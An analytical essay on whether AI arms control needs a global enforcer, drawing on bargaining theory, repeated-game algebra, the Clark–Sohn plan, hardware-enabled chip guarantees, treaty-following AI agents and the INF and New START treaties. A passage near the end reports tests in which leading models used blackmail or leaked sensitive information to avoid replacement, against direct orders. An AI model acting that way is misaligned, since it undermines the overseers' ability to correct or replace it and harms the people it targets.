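# Whether a global governance body could make AI arms control agreements enforceable

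## Arms control, enforcement and the problem of trust between rivals

In an arms control agreement, states agree to limit the development, possession or use of a military capability. States have made such agreements about nuclear tests, poison gas, missiles and anti-personnel mines. An AI arms control agreement would limit military uses of AI, or the development of AI systems that could shift the balance of power between states. The leading AI powers have not yet concluded such a treaty.

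One obstacle is trust, because a government that gives up a weapon has to consider what happens if its rival keeps one. Some writers conclude that promises between rivals will never be enough. They think only a global governance body (a standing international institution that makes, checks or enforces rules for states) could make limits on AI credible, and only if it could overrule its members and use force against them. Others think two rivals can police each other well enough without one.

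Proposed limits on AI differ widely in scope. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) collects 49 proposals for new international AI bodies, and three kinds of limit recur in the military ones. Chesterman, a legal scholar, would ban autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control", meaning weapons that pick and attack targets with no person effectively in charge. Scharre, Horowitz, Khan and others would restrict AI's role in nuclear operations and set rules for marking autonomous weapons and keeping them out of certain areas. The campaign group PauseAI would require an international agency's approval for every new training run above a certain size. Training is the stage at which developers build a model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips. Limits on training reach furthest because the most capable systems serve business and science as well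 as armies, so a state that accepts such limits gives up some civilian and military benefits.

### Binding, verifiable, enforceable

A treaty is binding if it creates a legal duty, but a binding treaty may be neither verifiable nor enforceable. Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement, and enforcement means stopping or punishing a violation once someone has found it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret germ-weapons programme for years after joining it. An agreement can also be verifiable but unenforceable, if inspectors report a breach and no government is willing to act.

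Enforcement can be economic as well as military, and Maas and Villalobos review proposals for both. Trager and others propose that states put up trade barriers against any jurisdiction that fails to meet international AI standards. Nindler proposes resorting to military force in extreme cases, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council order sanctions or armed action. Either measure would count as enforcement if it stopped or punished a violator.

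So far there is little international verification or enforcement for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an overview by a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, sorts existing international initiatives by function and lists none that covers verification and enforcement. The overview was written before the UN's scientific panel on AI began work, but that panel's task is to assess evidence, and it has no power over states.

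The value of a promise to limit AI therefore depends on whether anyone would detect a violation, whether anyone would act on it, and whether the response would remove the gain from cheating. A treaty can do well on the first and fail on the other two.

### The ladder of international bodies

International institutions range from places to talk to (in theory) bodies that can coerce a state.

| Body | What it can do | Example |
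|---|---|---|
| Forum | Host talks and issue non-binding statements | The G7 group of rich democracies |
| Inspectorate | Check compliance and report on it | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites |
| Intergovernmental council | Order a response, if the governments that matter agree | The UN Security Council |
| Supranational authority | Bind members that voted against a decision | The European Union, where governments adopt many laws by majority |
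| Body with its own force | Coerce a violator without borrowing an army | None at world level; six European states signed a treaty for a common army in 1952, and France rejected it in 1954 |

An intergovernmental body can act only as far as its member governments agree, case by case, while a supranational body can make decisions that bind member states even when they vote against them. The UN Security Council has features of both. Its resolutions can bind every UN member, including those that had no vote, but each of its five permanent members has a veto, which lets it block a decision that the others support. The Council is therefore supranational for most states, but the five most likely to matter in an arms race can block any decision that would bind them.

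Much of the AI literature proposes what Maas and Villalobos describe as some sort of "IAEA for AI". Taken literally, that means an inspectorate, which helps mainly with detection. A few proposals would create much stronger bodies. Turchin and others want a UN-backed control agency that they openly say would be "functionally equivalent to a world government" for the purpose of containing AI. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy want a watchdog with legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful projects. At the other extreme, Maas and Villalobos report the familiar complaint about consensus forums that wide membership tends to yield the weakest terms everyone can accept, and that the result may not bind anyone.

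### The commitment problem

The standard account of why rivals cannot simply trust each other comes from the study of war. War is costly, so before any war there should be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it.

Fearon gave two main answers. The first is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to misstate them. The second is the commitment problem, where a deal both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nothing can force it to comply. Verification helps mostly with the first problem and much less with the second, which arises in his models even between states that understand each other's motives perfectly.

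His illustration is a pair of gunslingers in a town with no effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but each prefers peace to a gunfight. Leaving each other alone would suit them both better than a duel, and neither can believe the other's promise to do so. For states, Fearon turned this into a condition. Let *p*f be state A's chance of winning if it attacks first, *p*s its chance if it is the one attacked, and *c*A and *c*B the costs of war to the two sides, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. If

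*p*f − *p*s > *c*A + *c*B

then every peaceful division leaves at least one side better off attacking. Say A wins 70% of the time if it strikes first and 40% if it strikes second, and war costs each side a tenth of the stakes. The advantage of going first is 0.3, the combined cost is 0.2, and no promise of peace is safe. Fearon doubted that this extreme case is common. Even in July 1914, he noted, European leaders did not reason that way, and he thought that first-strike advantages more often do harm by shrinking the range of deals that could hold.

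Fearon took changes in power over time more seriously. Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but a stronger Russia would have had strong reason to push harder there, and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thought such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. On this account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it does not expect an attack.

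Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that the same mechanism lies behind all the cases Fearon described: a large, rapid shift in power. Take a state that is weak now and will soon be strong. To avoid war it must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting today. Part of that offer has to come from the future, and the rival knows that the rising state will never settle for less, later on, than its new strength could win it in a war. If the shift is big enough, everything the rising state can credibly offer still falls short. For patient states Powell's condition for war comes down to

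Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of victory and *d* is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a 20-point rise leaves room for a deal (0.16 against 0.2) and a 30-point rise does not (0.24 against 0.2).

Neither article is about AI, but their reasoning applies to AI arms control because a limit on weapons is also a bargain about future power. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, on the forum LessWrong, claims that commitment problems, more than private information, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work).

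Fearon argues that the absence of a world government does not by itself explain any war, because states also lack one in peacetime. An explanation has to show what would give a state reason to break its word in the particular case. Anyone who says that AI limits need an enforcer likewise has to show what would give a state reason to break those limits.

### Two states and a promise not to race

A simple game shows the incentive. Two states have agreed to limit their AI development, and each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to comply or to race. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with state A's first and state B's second. Higher numbers are better.

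| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If rival B complies with the agreement, rival A gets a payoff of 3 by complying and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both complied. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Signing the agreement doesn't change the outcome because it doesn't change the payoffs.

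The result depends on the ranking, which is open to dispute. A government might believe that racing alone is more dangerous to itself than joint restraint, perhaps because it doubts that it could control what it built. Its payoff for racing alone would then drop below 3. If both governments believed this, each would want to comply as long as it expected the other to, and they would be left with a coordination problem (a "stag hunt"). Fearon, writing about pre-emptive war, thought that two states could easily solve such a problem by talking. People who disagree about whether AI needs an enforcer partly disagree about which of these games the major powers are in.

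Suppose, though, that it is the prisoner's dilemma. Rivals usually meet more than once, and repetition can change the answer. *Repeated Games*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through the case with exactly these payoffs, for which the usual letters are:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a lone cheater gets (5).
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets when both comply (3).
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both race (1).
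- *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what a lone complier gets (0).

The weight a government puts on the future also matters. Economists write it as δ (delta), the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A government with δ = 0.9 values a payoff in the next round at nine-tenths of the same payoff now. A government that expects the contest to end soon has a low δ.

Now let each state follow a harsh rule: comply until the other cheats, then race for ever. A state that always complies collects *R* in every round, and the discounted sum of that stream is *R*/(1 − δ). A state that cheats collects *T* once and *P* in every round after that, which comes to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

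*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, cheating yields an average of 2.6 a round against 3 for complying, so the agreement holds. At δ = 0.3, cheating yields 3.8, and the agreement collapses. An agreement that meets the condition is self-enforcing. Each party keeps it without any action by an outside body, because it would lose more from the other's retaliation than it would gain by cheating.

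That is the best case for a two-party deal. A larger payoff for cheating would raise the threshold, to 0.75 if *T* is 9 and to 0.9 if *T* is 21. Milder retaliation also makes cheating harder to deter. *Game Theory*, a set of university lecture notes (Slantchev, 2004), shows that in a game with the same proportions, a single round of punishment never deters cheating, and two rounds deter it only if δ is at least about 0.62. Cooperation also fails if both sides know when the last round will come. Both cheat in that round because there is no future cooperation left to protect. Knowing this, both cheat in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

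Slow detection weakens an agreement in a similar way. The derivation assumes that the victim notices cheating at once and retaliates in the next round. If a cheater can race unnoticed for *n* rounds, it collects *T* in each, and the same algebra requires δ to the power *n* to be at least 0.5. The weight on the future, δ, must therefore be at least about 0.71 for two hidden rounds and 0.87 for five. Better verification can thus make an agreement self-enforcing without adding any power to punish.

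Even where the condition holds, cooperation is possible but not assured. If two states each expect the other to race, both will race, and neither gains by changing course alone. The calculation also assumes that the victim of cheating can still retaliate. Fearon's gunslingers do not meet this assumption, however much they care about the future, because a man shot in the back cannot retaliate. The same would be true of a state whose rival had cheated its way to a decisive advantage, a lead so large that other states can no longer constrain the leader.

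## The argument for a common enforcer

The idea of a common enforcer, a third body that the parties create to detect violations and act against the violator, is much older than AI. Its supporters want one for the case where one side can no longer retaliate.

### From Hobbes to the world federalists

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people living without a government can make agreements but cannot rely on them, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform later. He wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words," and proposed a sovereign strong enough to make breaking an agreement worse for people than keeping it. Hobbes noticed that kings live with one another in this same condition, armed and watchful, but he did not propose a sovereign over them. He thought their rivalry does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a state,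 because kings protect their subjects' work and trade.

Nuclear weapons made that reassurance harder to accept. In a radio address in May 1946, Albert Einstein called for a world government that alone would possess offensive arms. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) traces the idea to the founding of the League of Nations, when a committee under the French politician Léon Bourgeois proposed an international force. The British and American delegations refused, and President Wilson argued that Americans would not accept foreign inspection of their military. The League did assemble one international force of about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers, who kept order during a plebiscite in the Saar without having to use their weapons.

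*Global Peace Enforcement* (2003), from the British branch of the Pugwash scientists' disarmament movement, bluntly states the premise behind plans for a common enforcer. It says that only national armed forces acting in their own interest can enforce international law at present, and that this "makes armament races inevitable". That claim is too strong, since a self-enforcing agreement can hold without any third party, but it does describe the cases where such an agreement fails.

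Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, produced the most detailed plan, *World Peace through World Law* (1958). The historian Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, describes it as a minimal world government, with authority over war and armaments but not humanity's other problems. The world's people would elect the UN General Assembly, which would pass binding laws. An Executive Council without a veto would replace the Security Council and carry out those laws. Every state would disband its armed forces in steps over ten years, leaving a World Peace Force as the only army. World courts could try individuals, including heads of government, for breaking the rules. This was meant to keep enforcement close to police work, since the world body could arrest officials and might not have to fight their countries.

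Clark and Sohn proposed a force of 200,000 to 600,000 people, according to *Why We Need an International Standing Civilian Protection Service* (Johnstone, 2020). Lopez-Claros and his co-authors, who want to revive the plan, propose 600,000 to 1.2 million full-time professionals and estimate that 800,000 would cost roughly $150 billion a year. Neither force could count on defeating a fully armed superpower, but Clark and Sohn's was supposed to be large enough because nobody else would have an army.

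Something close to this was briefly official American policy. The US State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961) set out a programme of complete disarmament in three stages:

- In the first, the United States and the Soviet Union would each cut their forces to 2.1 million and stop making nuclear material for weapons. A new International Disarmament Organization would check the cuts and decide when the next stage could begin.
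- In the second, states would make further cuts and set up a permanent UN Peace Force.
- By the end of the third, "no state would have the military power to challenge" that force.

The reasoning was that nations were unlikely to give up their means of protecting themselves unless something else protected them. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) turned the programme into a treaty outline.

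Baratta recounts that Washington and Moscow had by then agreed on a joint text, the McCloy–Zorin agreement of September 1961, which included an inspection body not subject to any veto. The Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War then pushed it aside, and both sides deployed intercontinental missiles instead. He blames "the insecurities and nationalist traditions of a world without order". If he is right, the same insecurity that the plan was meant to cure stopped governments from adopting it.

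### The premises

Writers on AI have taken over much of this reasoning but usually aim at less. Clark and Sohn would have disarmed states altogether, whereas most AI proposals would control one technology and leave armies and nuclear arsenals in national hands. Some of them still call for force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a moratorium on the most advanced systems, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. States could do that without any common body, so a willingness to use force does not by itself make someone a supporter of a common enforcer. The full argument needs more:

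1. Rival states would each be better off if all of them limited dangerous AI than if all of them raced.
2. Each state would nevertheless do best by racing while the others held back.
3. A promise to hold back is therefore credible only if cheating would cost more than it gains.
4. In a deal between two states, only the other party can impose that cost, and only while it is strong enough to do so.
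5. A state that cheated its way to a decisive advantage in AI would be beyond the other party's reach.
6. A body with authority to make rules for all the parties, and with enough force to stop a violator in time, could impose the cost where the other party could not.

The premises support the claim that a global governance body would be sufficient to enforce limits on AI, but not the usual, stronger conclusion that one is necessary. Showing that it is necessary also requires ruling out less demanding arrangements, such as a leading state that finds a way to bind itself, or technology that makes cheating impossible.

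### What a decisive advantage does to a two-party deal

In the repeated game described earlier, both states get 3 a round when they comply and 1 when they race, and a lone cheater gets 5. The agreement holds if each government's weight on the future, δ, is at least 0.5. Now let the lone cheater get 20 and leave everything else alone. The threshold becomes

(20 − 3)/(20 − 1) = 17/19 ≈ 0.89

A government with δ = 0.8 would have kept the original agreement but will break this one, because cheating now averages 4.8 a round (20 once, then 1 in every later round), compared with 3 for complying.

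This calculation assumes that the victim can retaliate from the second round on. If the cheater has a permanent lead, the cheater collects 20 in every later round too. Cheating is then worth 20/(1 − δ) and complying 3/(1 − δ), so cheating is worth more at every value of δ. Patience normally supports cooperation, but here it increases the total gain from cheating, 17/(1 − δ), from 34 at δ = 0.5 to 170 at δ = 0.9.

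A government doesn't have to be certain of a permanent lead for this to matter. Let *w* be the chance that cheating produces one, and assume that otherwise retaliation begins in the next round as before. Complying is at least as good when

3 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + δ[20*w* + (1 − *w*)]

Even for a government that weights the future almost as heavily as the present (δ close to 1), this requires 3 ≥ 1 + 19*w*, so *w* can be at most 2/19, or about 0.105. With these invented payoffs, a one-in-nine chance of permanent dominance is enough to make the agreement fail.

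It is very uncertain whether AI could produce such a lead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the jump in military capability would have to be extremely rapid, since other states could keep pace with a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. They argue that it would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a rival could no longer credibly threaten to strike back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also doubt that all the technical requirements would be met, but they point out that a foreign government that doesn't know whether a decisive advantage is possible might still fear one, and even start a war to prevent it.

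Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals by committing in advance not to threaten their survival, even if it gained the power to do so. They find two obstacles. The first is that AI could make a country so much richer and stronger that a penalty that looks large today, such as a damaged reputation or a forfeited sum of money, becomes trivial. An aggressive government could therefore imitate a restrained one until it had the advantage, then break its word. The second is that intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want more once they can get it, so rivals may doubt a promise even if they believe the people making it are sincere.

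They are less pessimistic when nobody knows who will win the race. A rival needs less reassurance to refrain from attacking if it is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would gain one or use it. The rival may also expect to catch up, so the promise would have to last only until then. But they judge the promise by whether it keeps rivals from starting a preventive war. Persuading those rivals to stop racing is harder, because a state may consider war too dangerous and still want to gain the advantage first.

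### What the enforcer would have to do

A common enforcer changes the calculation if it makes cheating a bad bet. Let *G* be what a violator gains over complying, *p* the probability that the body detects the violation, and *q* the probability that it acts once it has detected it. Assume that acting cancels the gain and also imposes a penalty *F*. The violator keeps *G* with probability 1 − *pq* and suffers *F* with probability *pq*, so cheating does not pay when

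*F* ≥ (1 − *pq*)*G*/(*pq*)

If the body can punish the violator but cannot undo the gain, the penalty has to be at least *G*/(*pq*), which is *G* more than if it could undo the gain. The table uses *G* = 17, the difference between the 20 that a lone cheater gets and the 3 it would get by complying.

| Chance of detection (*p*) | Chance of action (*q*) | Smallest penalty if action cancels the gain | Smallest penalty if the violator keeps the gain |
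|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 18.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 37.8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 68 | 85 |

When detection is good and action is certain, a small penalty is enough to deter violations. If the body acts on only half of the violations it finds, the penalty has to be about eleven times as large. Only the product of *p* and *q* matters, so inspectors who catch every violation but report to a council that acts on one in five (*p* = 1, *q* = 0.2) deter no better than inspectors who catch one in five and report to a council that always acts (*p* = 0.2, *q* = 1). If *q* is zero, no penalty is large enough, which is why a veto held by the violator or its ally is so damaging. Bertrand Russell made a similar point in the 1940s when he argued that war would end only when nobody could reasonably doubt that the aggressor would lose.

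The required penalty is also proportional to the gain. A permanent lead worth 170 would need a penalty of about 19 even with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 1. If a government believes its survival is at stake, no penalty may deter it. Katzke and Futerman think no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs in that case. For AI, the enforcer's most important power would therefore be to stop the project, which would cancel the gain.

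That power lasts only until a state gains a decisive advantage, after which the body can neither undo the gain nor impose a penalty. The time needed to detect a violation, decide on a response and carry it out must therefore total less than the time the violator needs to gain that advantage. If the violator needs twelve months, and the body needs six to find the violation, four to decide and one to act, the body succeeds with a month to spare. If technical progress cuts the twelve months to eight, the same body acts three months too late. This is a problem for the whole argument, because Katzke and Futerman consider a decisive advantage plausible only if progress is extremely fast. The conditions that make an enforcer most necessary therefore also leave it the least time.

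Shared law-making and shared force would help in different ways. A body that can make law by majority can redefine a violation as the technology changes, without negotiating a new treaty each time or letting the state most likely to break the rule block the change. It can also rule on a suspected breach in the name of all its members, so that the response looks less like an attack by a rival. Both effects should make action faster and more likely. A body with its own force doesn't have to borrow an army from governments that may prefer to stay out of the quarrel. Ranney, in *United Nations Peace Force*, lists three uses for a UN force: enforcing the outcomes of a system for settling disputes, deterring violence, and replacing national armies to a considerable extent. The body would need both powers, because an army that answers to no common law serves whoever commands it, and a strong state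 can ignore rulings that have no army behind them.

The force an enforcer needs depends on what arms the violator still has. A UN force of 600,000 might police a world without other armies, but an AI authority would face states that had kept theirs, including nuclear weapons. It could not expect to defeat the United States or China, so its best hope would be to control the machines themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a tamper-resistant security processor that could prove what a chip had done and make it follow agreed rules. Such a restriction would already be in place when a violation began, which would ease the problem of time. But Aarne and Petrie also expect attempts to tamper with the chips or build unregistered ones, and they assume that the threat of retaliation will deter the attempts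 that can be detected. Someone would still have to stop a government that expelled the inspectors and built its own chips.

### If racing alone is not worth winning

Katzke and Futerman reject the assumption, made throughout the argument above, that a state does best by racing while its rival holds back. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, they argue, racing is dangerous even for the leading state. Rivals might attack its data centres and chip factories before it finished the project. It might lose control of a system able to defeat any army, because it had rushed and left too little time for safety research. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it against their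 own country's institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table swaps these last two figures, which would contradict the surrounding text. Let *c* be the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 10*c* and racing has one of 2*c* + (1 − *c*), so restraint is better when *c* is above 1/9. With a threshold that low, even mediocre inspection could sustain an agreement. They think strong enforcement would probably be unnecessary, because the prospect of conflict with rivals "may be enforcement enough".

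This depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the required confidence would rise to one half, and above 10 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The value is low because states are assumed to want security, not dominance for its own sake. A government that did want dominance would score racing alone higher.

Another example shows how easily a race can start even between states that only want to survive. An American government thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it races. An agreement that brought the Chinese risk below 10% would reverse the decision. But if American engineers convinced their government that the risk of losing control was only 1%, the agreement would have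 to bring the Chinese risk below 1% as well. Confidence in the technology can therefore make a trust dilemma much more like the original problem.

If an agreement relies on the prospect of conflict, the penalty for cheating is a possible war between nuclear powers, with each side judging for itself whether the other has cheated. Before anyone used force, a common body might at least provide a shared finding about what had happened. This supports having a trusted inspectorate, but it does not establish the need for a world army.

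### Would rivals who could build an enforcer need one?

The most serious theoretical objection is that the plan is circular. Rivals would need a common force only if they distrusted each other, but that distrust would keep them from building it. Hobbes faces a similar problem, since people who cannot rely on any agreement must rely on the agreement that sets up the sovereign. The disarmament plans of 1961 seem to support the objection, as does the caution of some recent proposals. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would halt progress towards superintelligence, puts the United States and China in charge of the governing council and supports each country's own efforts to check on the other.

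The objection is too broad because it treats trust as a single quantity. A government can believe that its rival wants an agreement today but doubt that it will still want one in ten years, when the balance of power or the people in office have changed. Two governments in this position face a commitment problem and have good reason to bind their successors while neither is far ahead. They can also trust a mechanism without trusting each other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs did not match. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, although both would still have to trust the casing around the two processors.

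The objection is stronger as a prediction about what states will accept. A government that distrusts its rivals will want a veto over action against itself, but such a veto would stop the body from acting in the cases that matter most. Without one, the government would have to entrust its security to a body that its rivals might come to dominate, or that might abuse its power. Distrust therefore tends to produce weak institutions, because those are the ones states will accept.

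One reply is that states could pool their power in stages. Under the State Department's 1961 programme, no stage could begin until inspectors had confirmed that the previous one was complete, and no step was to harm any state's security. The repeated game shows why this could help. If cheating at each stage yields only 4 instead of 20, the weight states must place on the future for cooperation to hold falls from 0.89 to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. Each successful stage also gives the parties evidence about one another, which a single grand bargain cannot do.

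Nuclear inspection offers a limited precedent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that fear of nuclear war led states to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency that they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or as an affront to sovereignty. But the states that accepted a duty of full inspection had no nuclear weapons, and the recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals outside it. Governments would also have to fear advanced AI roughly as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which the paper assumes.

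Staging works best when a capability divides into small pieces, as troops and missiles do. If one undeclared training run could yield a decisive advantage, most of the danger would fall in a single stage, and staging would work badly. Clark and Sohn allowed ten years for disarmament, and AI capabilities would keep growing during a transition that long unless the first stage froze them. European governments pooled important powers step by step, though their plan for a common army failed. Staging is a good answer to the claim that an enforcer is impossible, but rivals may not be able to finish building one before they need it.

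A more speculative reply is to have AI systems enforce the agreements. No human institution can guarantee how it will behave in thirty years, because its staff and those who control it will change. An AI system might offer that guarantee if its builders could give it fixed rules and show that it would keep following them. Rivals could train such a system jointly, inspect each other's models, and place weapons under its control a few at a time.

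Under this arrangement, states would have to trust the machine instead of their rivals. No one can yet reliably predict what a model will do by examining its internal numbers, and one party might secretly sabotage the joint training. Current agents give little reason for confidence. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, cites tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when faced with replacement or a change of goals, often against direct orders. A system fit to control the world's weapons would probably have to be highly capable, so one state might gain a decisive advantage while it was being built. An enforcer that never changed would also preserve whatever division of power existed when it took over, however unjust. For now, the argument shows that a solution is conceivable, but no government could base a treaty on it.

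The main proposal in *Treaty-Following AI* is more modest. It concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would loyally carry out its government's instructions but refuse any action that broke a designated treaty. If two states had agreed not to attack each other's power grids, an agent ordered to plan such an attack would check the order against the treaty and refuse. The treaty would then be partly self-executing, because the agents needed to break it would not help.

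The idea bears on the commitment problem. A state that is behind in AI may accept limits in return for a promised share of the benefits, then worry that the leading state will break its promise once the gap has grown. Breaking it would be harder if the leading state's own AI agents were bound to deliver the share. The article also describes what may happen if agents are not bound in this way. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press about them, and they may fear foreign sanctions or prosecution at home. An agent loyal to its government and indifferent to the law would not be restrained in these ways. It might even break a treaty without being told to. Its government could then deny responsibility, and other states would be unable to tell whether the denial was honest.

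The proposal depends on technical and legal conditions that nobody has yet met, as the article acknowledges. Developers still struggle to make agents obey constraints reliably, and attackers can hijack them. Even a reliable agent can only refuse work that it is given. A government could use unconstrained agents in a secret data centre, or have people do the prohibited work, so its rivals would still need to know which systems it was running. Treaty-following agents could reduce the gain from cheating, and perhaps the need for intrusive inspection, but they would not provide an enforcer to act against a government that decided to replace them.

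## The INF Treaty and New START as two-party deals without an enforcer

The claim that AI arms control needs a common enforcer depends partly on how badly two rivals manage without one. The best evidence comes from Washington and Moscow, which limited each other's nuclear missiles for decades under treaties that no third party policed. Two of these, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and New START of 2010, gave each side unusually thorough rights to inspect the other, and both have now ended.

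### How the INF Treaty worked

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began fielding the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit targets across Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by offering to negotiate and planning to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks just before those missiles were due, and formal negotiations resumed only in 1985. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev later signed banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. Missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 were American, according to International Information Programs, a US government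 information service.

Each side first gave the other the coordinates of its missile bases and the number of missiles at each, such as the 101 at Greenham Common in England, and updated the figures every six months. Each then sent its own citizens to check. Besides visits to confirm the first declarations and watch the missiles being destroyed, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The host learned which site the inspectors had chosen only after they landed, and had nine hours to get them there.

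One Soviet factory, at Votkinsk near the Urals, posed a special problem. It had assembled SS-20s, and it still assembled a legal long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's. The United States therefore won the right to keep up to 30 inspectors at the factory gate for as long as 13 years. Soviet inspectors got the same right at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. The inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, sets out the procedure:

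1. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle leaving through the gate, and had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile.
2. For anything larger, the host had to declare whether there was a missile of that size inside. If the host said no, it had to prove it, for example by opening the containers.
3. If the host said yes, inspectors could weigh the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also look inside and measure the missile.

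The two governments discussed disputes in a joint commission, which met whenever either asked. It had no independent members and could not impose a ruling.

### The dispute over the 9M729

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land, which the treaty allowed in tests of ship- or air-launched missiles, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

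Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 it put the 9M729's canister on display near Moscow. American officials stayed away because nobody could tell the missile's range by looking at it from outside. The treaty defined range as the distance a cruise missile could cover before its fuel ran out.

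The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001, several years before the tests that Coats described. American intelligence still found the missile, which suggests that detection was slow but possible. The American response was weak. The United States complained for years, blacklisted two Russian companies in 2017 and left the treaty in August 2019. Leaving allowed it to build similar missiles, but Russia kept the ones it had.

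China gave both governments another reason to lose interest in the treaty. It had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the range the treaty banned. Putin was complaining as early as 2007 that other countries could have weapons that Russia could not.

### New START and what came after it

New START covered the long-range weapons the two countries aim at each other's territory. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The *New START Fact Sheet* (2021) from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, records that both sides met these limits by the February 2018 deadline.

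New START gave each side 18 inspections a year. In one type, inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile, with covers hiding the warheads' design. Warheads on bombers were harder to count, so the parties agreed to count each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Instead of placing inspectors at factory gates, the treaty gave each side 48 hours to report any missile leaving a factory, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. By February 2023 the two governments had carried out 328 inspections and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications.

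Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally barred them in August 2022, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access, and then called off a meeting of the treaty's commission, according to the Arms Control Association. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending participation. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says Russia then stopped providing any of the data the treaty required. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return, a proportionate response that left both sides with less information.

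Russia nevertheless seems to have stayed at or near the limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* says Russia continued to honour them. American officials, though, judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, but were confident that it had not done so by a large amount.

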